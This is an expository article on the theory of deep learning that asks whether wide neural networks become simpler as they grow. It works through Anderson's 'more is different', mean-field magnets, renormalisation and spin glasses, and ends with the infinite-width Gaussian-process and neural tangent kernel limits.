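# Do Large Neural Networks Become Simpler? "More Is Different" in Deep Learning Theory

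## What does "more is different" mean, and what does it claim about neural networks?

Four litres of air at room temperature contain roughly 10²³ molecules. A full mechanical description would give six numbers for each molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity. Someone who only wants the pressure can ignore nearly all of this detail. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure P from the volume V, the temperature T and the amount of gas n, with R a constant. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of molecules, an idealisation called the thermodynamic limit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the law still describes ordinary parcels of gas accurately.

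A large interacting system shows emergent simplicity when far fewer quantities than it has parts describe the whole, and when that description improves as the system grows. A dilute gas is an easy case because its molecules rarely affect one another. Molecules in a liquid interact constantly, yet a simple description still works. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of fluid dynamics, which predicts how a fluid moves from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without reference to molecules. Since the 1990s, theorists have asked whether neural networks, the trainable functions behind modern artificial intelligence, also show emergent simplicity. The question has become associated with a physicist's slogan, "more is different", although the physicist meant something else by it.

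### Anderson's argument

"More is different" is the title of a 1972 essay in *Science* by Philip Anderson, a theorist of solids at Bell Laboratories and Cambridge. Anderson accepted reductionism, the view that everything in nature obeys the same small set of basic laws. But he disputed the conclusion many physicists drew from it, that only people who search for those laws do fundamental work and everyone else applies the results. That conclusion also assumes that anyone who knows the laws of the parts can work out the behaviour of the whole from them. Anderson called this assumption constructionism, and it can be false even if reductionism is true.

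Anderson ordered the sciences so that the objects of each obey the laws of the one before. Chemistry comes after many-body physics, cell biology after molecular biology, and the social sciences after psychology. But he argued that each step requires "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations". His historical evidence was superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, which physicists explained about 30 years after they had all the laws they needed. This delay is weak evidence on its own, because a problem can take 30 years just because it is hard. His better argument is about symmetry, and it considers what happens as molecules get larger.

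Ammonia has a nitrogen atom at the tip of a pyramid and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so a fixed pyramid would have an electric dipole, with a negative end and a positive end. In quantum mechanics, a stationary state, meaning one that does not change with time, cannot have a dipole, because it must have the same symmetry as the laws of motion, and those laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. The nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. The stationary state is an equal mixture of both pyramids, so it has no dipole.

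Heavier molecules flip more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should flip too, according to theory, but Anderson reported that nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps the handedness it had when a living organism made it. In certain crystals, a dipole runs through the entire solid, and no thermal or quantum disturbance could reverse it in a time comparable to the age of the universe. The same basic laws govern all these cases. The symmetry of those laws is, in Anderson's words, "not repealed, but broken". The prediction of zero dipole remains formally correct, but it is no help in describing an actual crystal of this kind.

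Anderson held that the break becomes mathematically sharp only in the limit N → ∞, where N is the number of parts. Finite systems only approach that limit, so no particular size marks the break. Ten particles whirling around each other have no well-defined shape, but a large atomic nucleus vibrates and rotates almost like a solid football.

The physicist Leo Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why a bulk property can jump only in an infinite system. For a system in equilibrium at temperature T, all the bulk properties follow from one sum, Z = Σ exp(−H/T), with a term for every possible arrangement of the parts, where H is the energy of that arrangement. If a magnet consists of finitely many atomic spins, each pointing up or down, then Z is a finite sum of smooth positive terms, so its logarithm is also smooth and no bulk property can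 jump. Under the heading "More is the same; infinitely more is different", Kadanoff describes an experimenter slowly reversing the external field on a cold magnet. The magnetisation is an order parameter, a single collective quantity that summarises the state of all the spins. In a small magnet it passes gradually through zero. The change is steeper in a bigger magnet, and in a very big one it is so steep that a casual observer would call it sudden.

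### Two readings of the phrase

Anderson argued that large systems obey *new* laws, which must be discovered at their own level. The argument does not imply that large systems become simpler. The essay ends with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Two decades later, in *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) called the essay an early manifesto for "developing complexity out of simplicity", which is nearly the opposite of the lesson people draw from the gas law.

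The phrase is now read in two ways. The first reading is that large systems gain surprising new behaviour. It is the closer of the two to Anderson's meaning, and it is common in writing about AI. Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, takes the essay to mean that quantitative growth can bring unexpected qualitative change, and applies the idea widely. In one of Steinhardt's examples, the price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, and learning from large collections of data then became a practical way to build AI. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites Anderson as a reason to expect abrupt reorganisation inside large networks. The physicist Ido Kanter (2026), in *More is different in AI*, uses the phrase to describe how the nodes of a trained network cooperate.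 According to Bar-Ilan University's summary of the paper, a single node already carries some information about the whole task, and many nodes together can do more than any of them alone.

On the second reading, large systems have a simpler description. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, insist that Anderson's maxim implies this. For them, "different" refers to the new coarse-grained variables in which the large system becomes predictable, and the change need not be sudden. They object that writers on language models mostly use "emergence" for abrupt new abilities and miss this point. Krakauer and colleagues give the idea more emphasis than Anderson did, but his essay does contain material that supports it. A crystal is new because its atoms break a symmetry by holding fixed positions relative to one another. These fixed positions also make the crystal respond to a push as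 one body, so a few numbers are enough to describe its motion.

The two readings are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A gas obeys a compact law without any sudden change as molecules are added, and a large network might acquire a surprising ability that nobody can describe in fewer terms than its billions of weights. What follows is about the second reading, which is that neural networks become easier to describe as they grow.

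Theorists who defend this idea for neural networks often don't use Anderson's slogan. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a textbook based on work with the mathematician Boris Hanin, opens with the premise that large numbers of elementary constituents make a theory simpler, which it takes from the history of thermodynamics. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) makes the same claim for deep learning, also without the phrase. The idea reached deep learning from statistical physics more generally, so Anderson's phrase is a convenient label for it and does not mean that he launched the theory of large networks.

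Large physical systems are not always simple to understand. A pane of glass has as many atoms as a crystal of the same size, yet Anderson wrote in 1991 that glass was still among the deepest puzzles in physics. Krakauer and colleagues identify a feature of neural networks that could make them difficult too. In physics and chemistry, complex behaviour comes from many near-identical parts that follow simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, whose complexity comes from a complicated environment and whose components are each changed individually by adaptation. Water molecules are alike, but each weight in a trained network has its own value, which training gave it for a reason. Krakauer and colleagues accept that such systems can still have global properties that make the microscopic details irrelevant, but they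 argue that this can't be assumed.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Its basic unit, the neuron, receives several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. A common choice of φ returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Most neurons also add a constant to the sum, called the bias, which shifts the level at which they respond. The formulas below omit it. Without the nonlinearity, stacking neurons would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

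Neurons that operate side by side form a layer, and each layer passes its results to the next. The number of neurons in a layer is the width n, and the number of layers is the depth L. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. The simplest interesting network has one hidden layer and an output layer that adds up the results, so L = 2:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to n.

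Here x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The list wᵢ holds the weights that neuron i applies to the input, wᵢ · x is the resulting weighted sum, and aᵢ is the weight that the output layer gives to neuron i. Simon and colleagues use this formula, with one extra overall multiplier, in a demonstration with n = 200 and inputs of two numbers. Each neuron has two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so even this small network has 600 parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

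The factor 1/n makes the output an average over neurons, but other factors, such as 1/√n, are possible. A network's parameterization is the rule for rescaling its initial weights, outputs and learning rates as it gets larger, and the choice of rule has large consequences.

Training fits the function to data. Suppose there are P examples, each an input xₚ with a desired output yₚ. The loss measures how far the network is from reproducing them, for instance by the average squared error:

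Loss(θ) = (1/P) Σₚ (f(xₚ; θ) − yₚ)²,

where θ stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a program computes the gradient ∇Loss, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

θ → θ − η ∇Loss(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. They ultimately care about the test loss, which is the same error measured on examples not used in training.

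Before training begins, a program initialises the network by drawing every weight at random from a simple probability distribution, typically a bell curve. Two networks with the same design and the same data therefore begin as different functions and finish with different weights. Anyone tracking individual weights would have to redo the analysis for every draw, which is one reason to look for quantities that come out nearly the same each time.

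For an input x, the outputs of the n hidden neurons, φ(w₁ · x) up to φ(wₙ · x), form the network's internal representation of x. Training changes this representation by changing the weights wᵢ. In a network with many layers, each layer computes its representation from the previous one. Roberts and Yaida regard the learning of useful representations as the real source of deep learning's power, so a theory that left it out would fail to explain most of that power.

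It may not be obvious in what sense the neurons interact. In the two-layer formula they do not seem to: each one reads the input and contributes its own term. The interaction appears in training. Applying the gradient descent rule to a single output weight aᵢ gives a change proportional to

−Σₚ (f(xₚ) − yₚ) φ(wᵢ · xₚ).

The first bracket is the error of the whole network, to which all n neurons contribute. If the other neurons have already removed the error on an example, that example does not change neuron i. No term links neuron i directly to neuron j, and the other neurons affect it only through one collective quantity, the output f. This is much like a molecule responding to the pressure of the gas around it, and it gives a more specific reason for hope than a general appeal to the successes of physics.

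### The claim in a form that can fail

Theorists of neural networks have one advantage over nineteenth-century physicists, which is that they already know what their system is made of. Roberts and Yaida point out that molecules were once a controversial conjecture, whereas engineers put the neurons into a network by hand. Simon and colleagues similarly note that researchers know the exact update rule used in training and can record every weight, gradient and loss value. A theory is still hard to develop because these known ingredients combine into complex dynamics with billions of coupled variables.

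Emergent simplicity is the claim that, despite this complexity, a few collective quantities suffice to predict a network's training and performance as it grows. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives a compact version in its dictionary of the two fields, which pairs overparameterization, the use of very many parameters relative to the data, with the thermodynamic limit, in which fluctuations vanish. The claim is hard to test when stated so briefly, and several of its terms need more precise definitions.

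"Grows" could refer to width or to depth, and the difference is large. Roberts and Yaida find that letting n go to infinity at fixed L makes everything simple, while letting L go to infinity at fixed n makes the mathematics hopeless. A "collective quantity" is an average or sum over many neurons, weights or examples. The test loss is one. Another is the similarity between the representations of two inputs x and x′,

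K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · x′).

"Few" must mean that the number of such quantities does not grow with the network, though it can still be large. With P = 1,000 training examples, there are 500,500 different similarities (counting each example with itself), however wide the network is. That is far fewer than the number of weights in a model with billions of them, but more than the 600 parameters in the toy network.

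In an early experiment, *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network with many neurons can do something non-trivial while most of its complexity drops out. It trained networks with 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 neurons in each hidden layer, under a suitable scaling, and compared their training curves. The curves nearly coincided at the larger widths, and the networks still performed non-trivially.

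The curves' agreement as the width doubles is good evidence that those networks approach a limit, but that limit could still be very complicated. The stronger test is to write and solve equations for the collective quantities alone, then compare the predicted training curve and test loss with those of a real network. The claim fails if the equations must include individual weights, or if their predictions stop improving as the network gets larger.

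## Why do large interacting systems become simpler?

A large system can be simple in three ways, and a neural network could be simple in one way but not another. A few order parameters, collective quantities that obey equations of their own, may be enough to describe the system. It may be self-averaging, which means that random fluctuations shrink with size and one large sample behaves like the average over all samples. Or it may show universality, which means that systems with different small-scale details behave alike on a large scale. A dilute gas is simple in all three ways. A few bulk quantities describe it, two flasks filled in the same way have the same pressure although their molecules are in different places, and helium obeys the same gas law as nitrogen.

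### Averages of many parts

Self-averaging is the easiest of these to derive. Let s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N be independent variables, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, like coin tosses. Their average is

m = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ.

The expected value of m is zero. Its typical distance from zero follows from the expected value of its square, written here with angle brackets:

⟨m²⟩ = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨sᵢ sⱼ⟩.

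The double sum has N² terms. The N terms with i = j are each 1, and the rest are zero because different tosses are independent. So ⟨m²⟩ = 1/N, and the spread of m is 1/√N. That is 0.1 for 100 tosses, 0.01 for 10,000, and about 3 × 10⁻¹² for 10²³. This is the law of large numbers, along with its rate of convergence. The average becomes predictable even though each toss is as random as ever.

Averaging can fail when every pair of parts is even slightly correlated. If ⟨sᵢ sⱼ⟩ = 0.01 for every pair, the same sum contains almost N² such terms, so ⟨m²⟩ never falls below 0.01 and m keeps a spread of about 0.1 however large N becomes. Averaging also fails when individual parts take extreme values too often. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2018) gives the example of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite.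 The average of a million draws from it has exactly the same distribution as one draw.

Molecules in a gas or liquid are not independent, so physicists needed a stronger result. Caprara and Vulpiani credit the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin with the main step. Khinchin took quantities that add up one contribution from each particle, and compared their average over a long time with their average over all states of the same energy. The two agree to within an error that shrinks as N^(−1/4), except for starting points whose total probability shrinks at the same rate. The proof relies on the large number of particles and hardly at all on how they move. It covered particles that do not interact, and Mazur and van der Linden later extended it to short-range forces. The result does not cover other quantities, such as the position of one molecule.

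### A magnet in which every part interacts

In the Curie–Weiss magnet every spin interacts with every other, so independence fails as badly as it can. Each spin sᵢ is again +1 (up) or −1 (down), and the energy of an arrangement is

H = −(J/N) Σ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over all pairs.

Each pair of spins contributes −J/N to the energy if they agree and +J/N if they disagree. The factor 1/N keeps the total energy proportional to N. Since sᵢ² = 1, the sum over pairs equals H = −JNm²/2 plus a constant. The energy therefore depends on the arrangement of spins only through the magnetisation m.

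There are 2^N arrangements, but they can now be grouped by their value of m. For large N, the number of arrangements in a group is roughly exp(N S(m)), where

S(m) = −((1+m)/2) ln((1+m)/2) − ((1−m)/2) ln((1−m)/2).

With β = 1/T, the sum Z = Σ exp(−H/T) becomes a sum over values of m:

Z ≈ Σ exp(N [S(m) + βJm²/2]).

Everything now turns on the N in front of the bracket. If some value of m makes the bracket only 0.01 smaller than its maximum, then at N = 10,000 its weight is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Only the maximum matters in the limit. The slope of S(m) is −artanh(m), so the bracket is flat where artanh(m) = βJm, which is the same as

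m = tanh(βJm).

One equation in one unknown has replaced 2^N states. Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013) derive the same equation differently in *Curie-Weiss magnet*, by rewriting the sum over states as an exact integral.

The other spins together act on any one spin like a magnetic field of strength Jm, and a single spin in that field has an average value of tanh(βJm). All the spins are alike, so this average must equal the m that produced the field, which gives the equation m = tanh(βJm). In a mean-field theory like this one, each part responds only to the average of the others, and the parts' responses must reproduce that average. Dmitry and Lauren explain the idea with a bakery in *Mean field sequence*. The economy determines whether the bakery survives, and the economy is nothing more than all its businesses together, yet it barely changes if the bakery closes.

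The solution depends on how the coupling compares with the temperature. Near m = 0, the curve tanh(βJm) has slope βJ. If βJ is less than 1, the curve stays closer to zero than the line m does, and m = 0 is the only solution. If βJ is greater than 1, the curve starts out steeper than the line, and since it can't exceed 1, it must cross the line again. For βJ = 1.5, starting with m = 1 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 0.905, 0.876, 0.865, 0.861 and eventually 0.859, which means about 93% of the spins point the same way. By symmetry, m = −0.859 is also a solution. So is m = 0, but the bracket has a minimum there, between its peaks at ±0.859.

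So the magnet has a phase transition at βJ = 1. As it cools past this point, its magnetisation m grows from zero. When the temperature is a small fraction t below the transition, m is roughly √(3t), so at one per cent below, m is already 0.17.

Self-averaging also survives the interaction between spins. For small m, the bracket is approximately ln 2 − (1−βJ)m²/2, so above the transition temperature m follows a bell curve with spread 1/√(N(1−βJ)). At βJ = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the spread is 0.014, compared with 0.01 for independent spins. *A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (Barhoumi-Andréani, Butzek and Eichelsbacher, 2023) presents this result, with bounds on how quickly the bell curve emerges. The problem with the correlated coin tosses does not arise here because the coupling between any two spins is only J/N, so their correlation fades as N grows.

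On the cold side, the magnetisation settles at +0.859 or −0.859 with equal probability, so its average over all samples is zero, a value that no single sample has. This is the broken symmetry that Anderson described. Large samples still match one another, but only once the sign is specified.

No real magnet has this form, because atoms in a crystal mostly affect their neighbours. Kochmański and colleagues call the infinite range of the interaction unphysical. Mean-field theory becomes a better approximation as the number of neighbours grows, because an average over many neighbours is closer to the average over the whole. Dmitry and Lauren therefore expect mean-field theory to suit neural networks, whose neurons often have thousands of connections.

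### Coarse-graining and universality

Renormalisation is a method for finding which small-scale details matter at large scales. It replaces each small group of parts with a single, coarser part, rescales the result to compare it with the original, and repeats. Jona-Lasinio shows in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* that the simplest example is the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent variables follow a bell curve.

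Start with independent variables that share some distribution. Add them in pairs, divide each sum by √2, and do the same to the results. The shape of a distribution can be described by a list of numbers called cumulants. The first is the mean and the second the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, the fourth how heavy its tails are, and for a bell curve every cumulant after the second is zero. Cumulants of independent variables add, so pairing doubles each of them, while dividing by √2 multiplies the k-th one by 2^(−k/2). One round therefore multiplies the k-th cumulant by

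2^(1−k/2).

This factor is exactly 1 for the variance, about 0.71 for the third cumulant and 0.5 for the fourth. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 of the original variables, the third cumulant has shrunk to 1/32 of its original value and the fourth to 1/1,024. Physicists call such fading details irrelevant. The mean's factor is √2, however, so any initial bias grows. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) illustrates this with loaded coins. After six rounds their distribution is close to a bell curve, but its centre has moved in the direction of the loading.

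Interacting parts need a more general method. The physicist Leo Kadanoff pictured a magnet near its transition as a collection of rigid blocks of spins, which could be any size because the spins are correlated over such long distances. Kenneth Wilson later eliminated the small-scale variables step by step, leaving fewer variables that interact with new strengths. Exactly at the transition, further coarse-graining of this kind eventually stops changing the description. Many different starting models lead to the same final description, so the systems they represent share the same large-scale behaviour.

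Experiments support this well. Close to a critical point, where a transition of this gradual kind occurs, the order parameter vanishes as a power of t. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* puts several very different systems in the universality class of the Ising model, in which spins on a grid interact with their neighbours. For a fluid at the end of its boiling line, the order parameter is the difference between the density and its critical value. For two liquids that are about to mix, it is the concentration. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists a measured power of 0.324 for a fluid. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists 0.324 for a mixture of perfluoroheptane and carbon tetrachloride, and 0.315 ± 0.015 for the magnet U₃P₄. Not all measurements agree this closely, and the values for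 mixtures range from 0.289 to 0.376.

The Curie–Weiss magnet correctly predicts a transition, but its power of 1/2 is clearly wrong for these systems, because in three dimensions each atom depends on a few neighbours whose fluctuations do not cancel. A mean-field theory can therefore be exactly solvable and qualitatively right, yet belong to the wrong universality class and give the wrong power.

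Universality also has limits. It covers the power but not the transition temperature, which differs from one fluid to another. Some details of the rules still matter in large systems. Caprara and Vulpiani simulated 50,000 particles that collide in random pairs and divide their combined energy at random. If every division is equally likely, the energies settle into the exponential distribution that physics predicts for a gas. Other division rules give other distributions, even with the same number of particles and total energy. For example, if each pair always divides its energy equally, all the particles end up with the same amount.

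### Why simple models need so few parameters

The Curie–Weiss magnet was simple from the start, since a single constant J described every interaction. Roberts asks how unusual this is, and counts the parameters that a theory of N parts might need. If any group of parts can have its own interaction, there are about 2^N groups and as many constants to measure. Such a theory would be useless, because measuring the constants would take about as many experiments as the theory could predict. If at most k parts can interact at once, the count falls to roughly N^k. If the parts sit on a grid and only neighbours interact, it is proportional to N. If the laws are also the same everywhere, the count does not depend on N.

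For 100 spins, the generic theory has about 10³⁰ constants. Allowing only interactions between pairs of spins leaves 4,950. If the spins sit on a 10 × 10 grid with opposite edges joined, and only neighbours interact, 200 remain. Translation symmetry, which makes the laws the same everywhere, reduces these to one constant, or two if horizontal and vertical links differ.

This argument is only about laws, and a model with one constant can still behave in complicated ways. It also doesn't fully explain the restrictions it describes. According to Roberts, universality gives a reason why interactions among many parts at once should be negligible, but it doesn't explain why interactions are local. Roberts speculates that observers could not exist in a universe without locality. Locality isn't strictly necessary, however, because the Curie–Weiss magnet has none and still needs only one constant.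 The magnet has a very strong symmetry instead, since any two spins can be exchanged. A trained neural network does not obviously have either advantage, because its connections are not confined to neighbours in space and its weights all differ.

Even when a model does have many parameters, most of them may not matter. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compression of a system's states, in which coarse variables predict what happens next, from compression of its parameters, in which behaviour depends on only a few combinations of them. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured the second kind directly. Their tool was the Fisher information matrix,

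g_μν = −⟨∂² ln P / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν⟩,

where P is the probability that the model gives to an observation and the θs are its parameters. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the observations depend on it. A combination is "stiff" if small changes to it are easy to detect. One with an eigenvalue 10¹⁰ times smaller would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data to measure.

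Their first model described particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters gave the probabilities of staying put or moving up to three places left or right. After one step, all seven were equally important, because the particles' positions revealed each probability separately. After several steps, some combinations of parameters mattered more than others. The stiffest was the rate at which particles appear or vanish, followed by their average drift and then the rate at which they spread out. These are the three constants of the standard diffusion equation. Later combinations describe finer features of the distribution's shape, and the ratio of each eigenvalue to the previous one falls as 1/time. The diffusion equation works for so many substances because these finer features become too hard to detect over long times.

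Machta and colleagues then took an Ising model on a 64 × 64 grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the external field and for couplings between nearby spins. They coarse-grained it by observing fewer and fewer of the spins. Two combinations of parameters remained stiff, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the field, while the others had less and less effect on the observed spins.

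In both models, the compression appeared only when the observations became coarse. So how simple a system is depends on what someone wants to predict about it. Machta and colleagues also found such hierarchies in models with no obvious coarse scale, including a model of cell signalling and a small neural network. They observed the hierarchy in these models, but without the explanation that physics provides for the first two.

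### Where size does not simplify

At a critical point, self-averaging becomes much weaker. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, the term (1−βJ)m²/2, which kept m close to zero, vanishes when βJ = 1. The next term in the expansion then makes the probability of m proportional to exp(−Nm⁴/12), so the spread shrinks only as N^(−1/4). With 10,000 spins the spread is about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 100 million spins. In an Ising magnet at the critical point, patches of aligned spins occur at every size up to that of the whole system, so no block is large enough to be independent of the next.

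But universality is also most striking at critical points, where two parameters are enough to describe the Ising model. The senses of simplicity can therefore conflict. Near a critical point, fluctuations in many materials follow the same simple statistical law, while the state of any one sample is harder to predict.

Spin glasses are a more serious exception because the difficulty persists over a whole range of temperatures. *Nobel Lecture* (Parisi, 2023) describes the original example, gold with a few per cent of iron. The iron atoms sit at random places, and the distance between two of them determines whether the energy is lower when their spins agree or when they disagree. Some of these conditions are incompatible, which physicists call frustration. For example, if A must agree with B, and B with C, but A must disagree with C, no arrangement satisfies all three conditions.

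David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a solvable model of a spin glass in which every spin interacts with every other, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet, but each pair has its own random coupling. They assumed that a single number would again serve as the order parameter. This gave an entropy of −0.16 at zero temperature, which is impossible because entropy is the logarithm of a number of states, and there is always at least one state. Parisi tried an order parameter with more structure and got −0.01. Repeating the refinement infinitely many times brought the entropy to zero, but it turned the order parameter into a function, q(x), with x between 0 and 1.

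The function describes how similar two states of the same sample are. If two copies with identical couplings reach equilibrium independently, their overlap is (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢτᵢ, where σᵢ and τᵢ are the values of spin i in the two copies. In an ordinary cold magnet the overlap is either +m² or −m², as *Spin Glasses* explains, so at βJ = 1.5 it is +0.74 or −0.74. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, x is the probability that the overlap is at most q, and the overlap can take a continuous range of values because there are infinitely many equilibrium states. Until recently, mathematicians had a complete description of this kind only near the transition. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that without an external field the range is an interval with no gaps at every temperature below the transition, so no finite list of overlaps can describe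 it.

Self-averaging also fails for the distribution of overlaps, which differs from one sample to another even when N is infinite. Parisi recalls that he first thought a theory with such consequences must be wrong. But the free energy per spin, from which the energy and entropy follow, is the same for every large sample. Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula for it, building on work by Francesco Guerra. The model has about N²/2 random couplings, but its bulk properties depend on one function that does not depend on the particular couplings. That function is far more complicated than a single magnetisation but far simpler than the full list of couplings.

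Physicists still disagree about whether this picture applies to real spin glasses. Parisi holds that simulations in three dimensions agree well with it. According to *On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass* (2026), most researchers accept it above six dimensions, but a rival theory allows only two equilibrium states, and reversing every spin in one gives the other. If the rival theory is right, a real spin glass would be much closer to an ordinary magnet, and the infinitely many states would result from letting every spin interact with every other.

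## What happens to a network when its width first goes to infinity?

Before training, a wide network's weights are independent random numbers, like coin tosses, so its output is a sum of independent terms and the central limit theorem applies. Radford Neal used this fact in 1996 to find the first infinite-width limit of a neural network. In 2018 several groups extended Neal's result to deep networks, and Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what gradient descent does to a network in this limit. Their description of training is extremely simple, but it leaves out representation learning.

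### The random network

Take a network with one hidden layer and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x).

All the weights are independent draws from bell curves with mean zero, and each aᵢ has variance 1. For a given input the n terms are independent, because each neuron has its own weights. Each term has mean zero, because aᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive. The spread of the sum is proportional to √n, which the factor 1/√n cancels. With a factor of 1/n, the initial output would shrink to zero as the network widened. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) approaches a bell curve as n → ∞, for almost any φ.

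The same holds for several inputs at once: the outputs f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on follow a joint bell curve. A random function with this property for every finite set of inputs is called a Gaussian process. This one has mean zero, so its covariance describes it completely:

⟨f(x) f(x′)⟩ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨aᵢ aⱼ⟩ ⟨φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wⱼ · x′)⟩ = ⟨φ(w · x) φ(w · x′)⟩.

The terms with i ≠ j vanish because aᵢ and aⱼ are independent. The remaining terms give the expected value of K(x, x′), the similarity between the representations of the two inputs.

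In a deeper network the argument works one layer at a time, as Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*. Let C_l(x, x′) be the covariance between the weighted sums that a neuron in layer l computes for the two inputs. If each weight has variance σ²/n, then

C_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ² ⟨φ(u) φ(v)⟩,

where u and v are jointly Gaussian, with variances C_l(x, x) and C_l(x′, x′) and covariance C_l(x, x′). The recursion starts from the inputs, with C₁(x, x′) = σ² x · x′/d, where d is the number of entries in each input.

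The common activation function that sets negative sums to zero is called ReLU. Half of the draws of u are negative and contribute nothing, so ⟨φ(u)²⟩ is half the variance of u. This gives

C_{l+1}(x, x) = (σ²/2) C_l(x, x).

A weight variance of 2/n keeps the signal the same size in every layer. After ten layers, a variance of 1/n would shrink the signal's variance to about a thousandth of its original value, and a variance of 3/n would increase it 58-fold.

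Even at 2/n, the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer. If it is cos θ in one layer, then in the next it is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Two perpendicular inputs start with a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 over the next four layers and then approaches 1. A very deep random network therefore loses most of the distinctions between its inputs, even at infinite width.

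### Why training stays simple

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the central limit theorem no longer obviously applies. The limit survives because each weight barely moves, which a count of powers of n can show. The derivatives of the output are

∂f/∂aᵢ = φ(wᵢ · x)/√n and ∂f/∂wᵢ = aᵢ φ′(wᵢ · x) x/√n,

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Both are of order 1/√n. Write eₚ = f(xₚ) − yₚ for the error on training example p, and absorb the constant 2/P from the loss into the learning rate η. One step of gradient descent then changes aᵢ by

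Δaᵢ = −η Σₚ eₚ φ(wᵢ · xₚ)/√n.

If the other factors are close to 1, the change is about 1% at n = 10,000 and 0.1% at n = 1,000,000. The weights wᵢ move by similarly small amounts.

The output changes much more. Neuron i changes it by Δaᵢ multiplied by the derivative φ(wᵢ · x)/√n, which is of order 1/n, and there are n neurons. Their changes add up to

−η Σₚ eₚ (1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · xₚ) = −η Σₚ K(x, xₚ) eₚ,

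which is of order 1 however wide the network is. The initial terms of f had random signs and mostly cancelled. The changes do not cancel, because gradient descent chooses all of them to reduce the same errors.

Including the changes in wᵢ gives the full result for a small step:

Δf(x) = −η Σₚ Θ(x, xₚ) eₚ,

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · x′) + (x · x′) (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ · x) φ′(wᵢ · x′).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, and this one determines how much an error on one input changes the output on another. For any network, Θ(x, x′) is the sum of the product ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ over all weights θ.

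Both parts of Θ are averages over neurons, so Θ is self-averaging, meaning that two networks with different random weights have the same kernel in the limit. During training, each term in the averages changes by only about 1/√n, so in the limit Θ keeps its initial value. Jacot and colleagues proved both results for networks of any fixed depth, letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another.

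The problem is solvable because Θ stays constant. In an ordinary network, the equation for f contains Θ, the equation for Θ contains a third quantity built from second derivatives, and so on without end. Bahri and colleagues compare this chain of equations to one in the statistical physics of gases. At infinite width the chain stops at Θ, and the later equations supply the corrections for finite width.

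With Θ fixed, the P training errors obey a linear equation. For small steps its solution after t steps is

e(t) = exp(−ηΘt) e(0),

where e is the list of errors and Θ is now the P × P matrix of kernel values between training examples. Suppose there are two examples, with Θ = 1 for each example with itself and 0.8 between them. The matrix has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. The error that the two examples share decays as exp(−1.8ηt), while the difference between their errors decays as exp(−0.2ηt). At ηt = 5, the shared part has fallen to about 0.01% of its initial value, but 37% of the difference remains. The network quickly learns what similar examples have in common and is slow to tell them apart.

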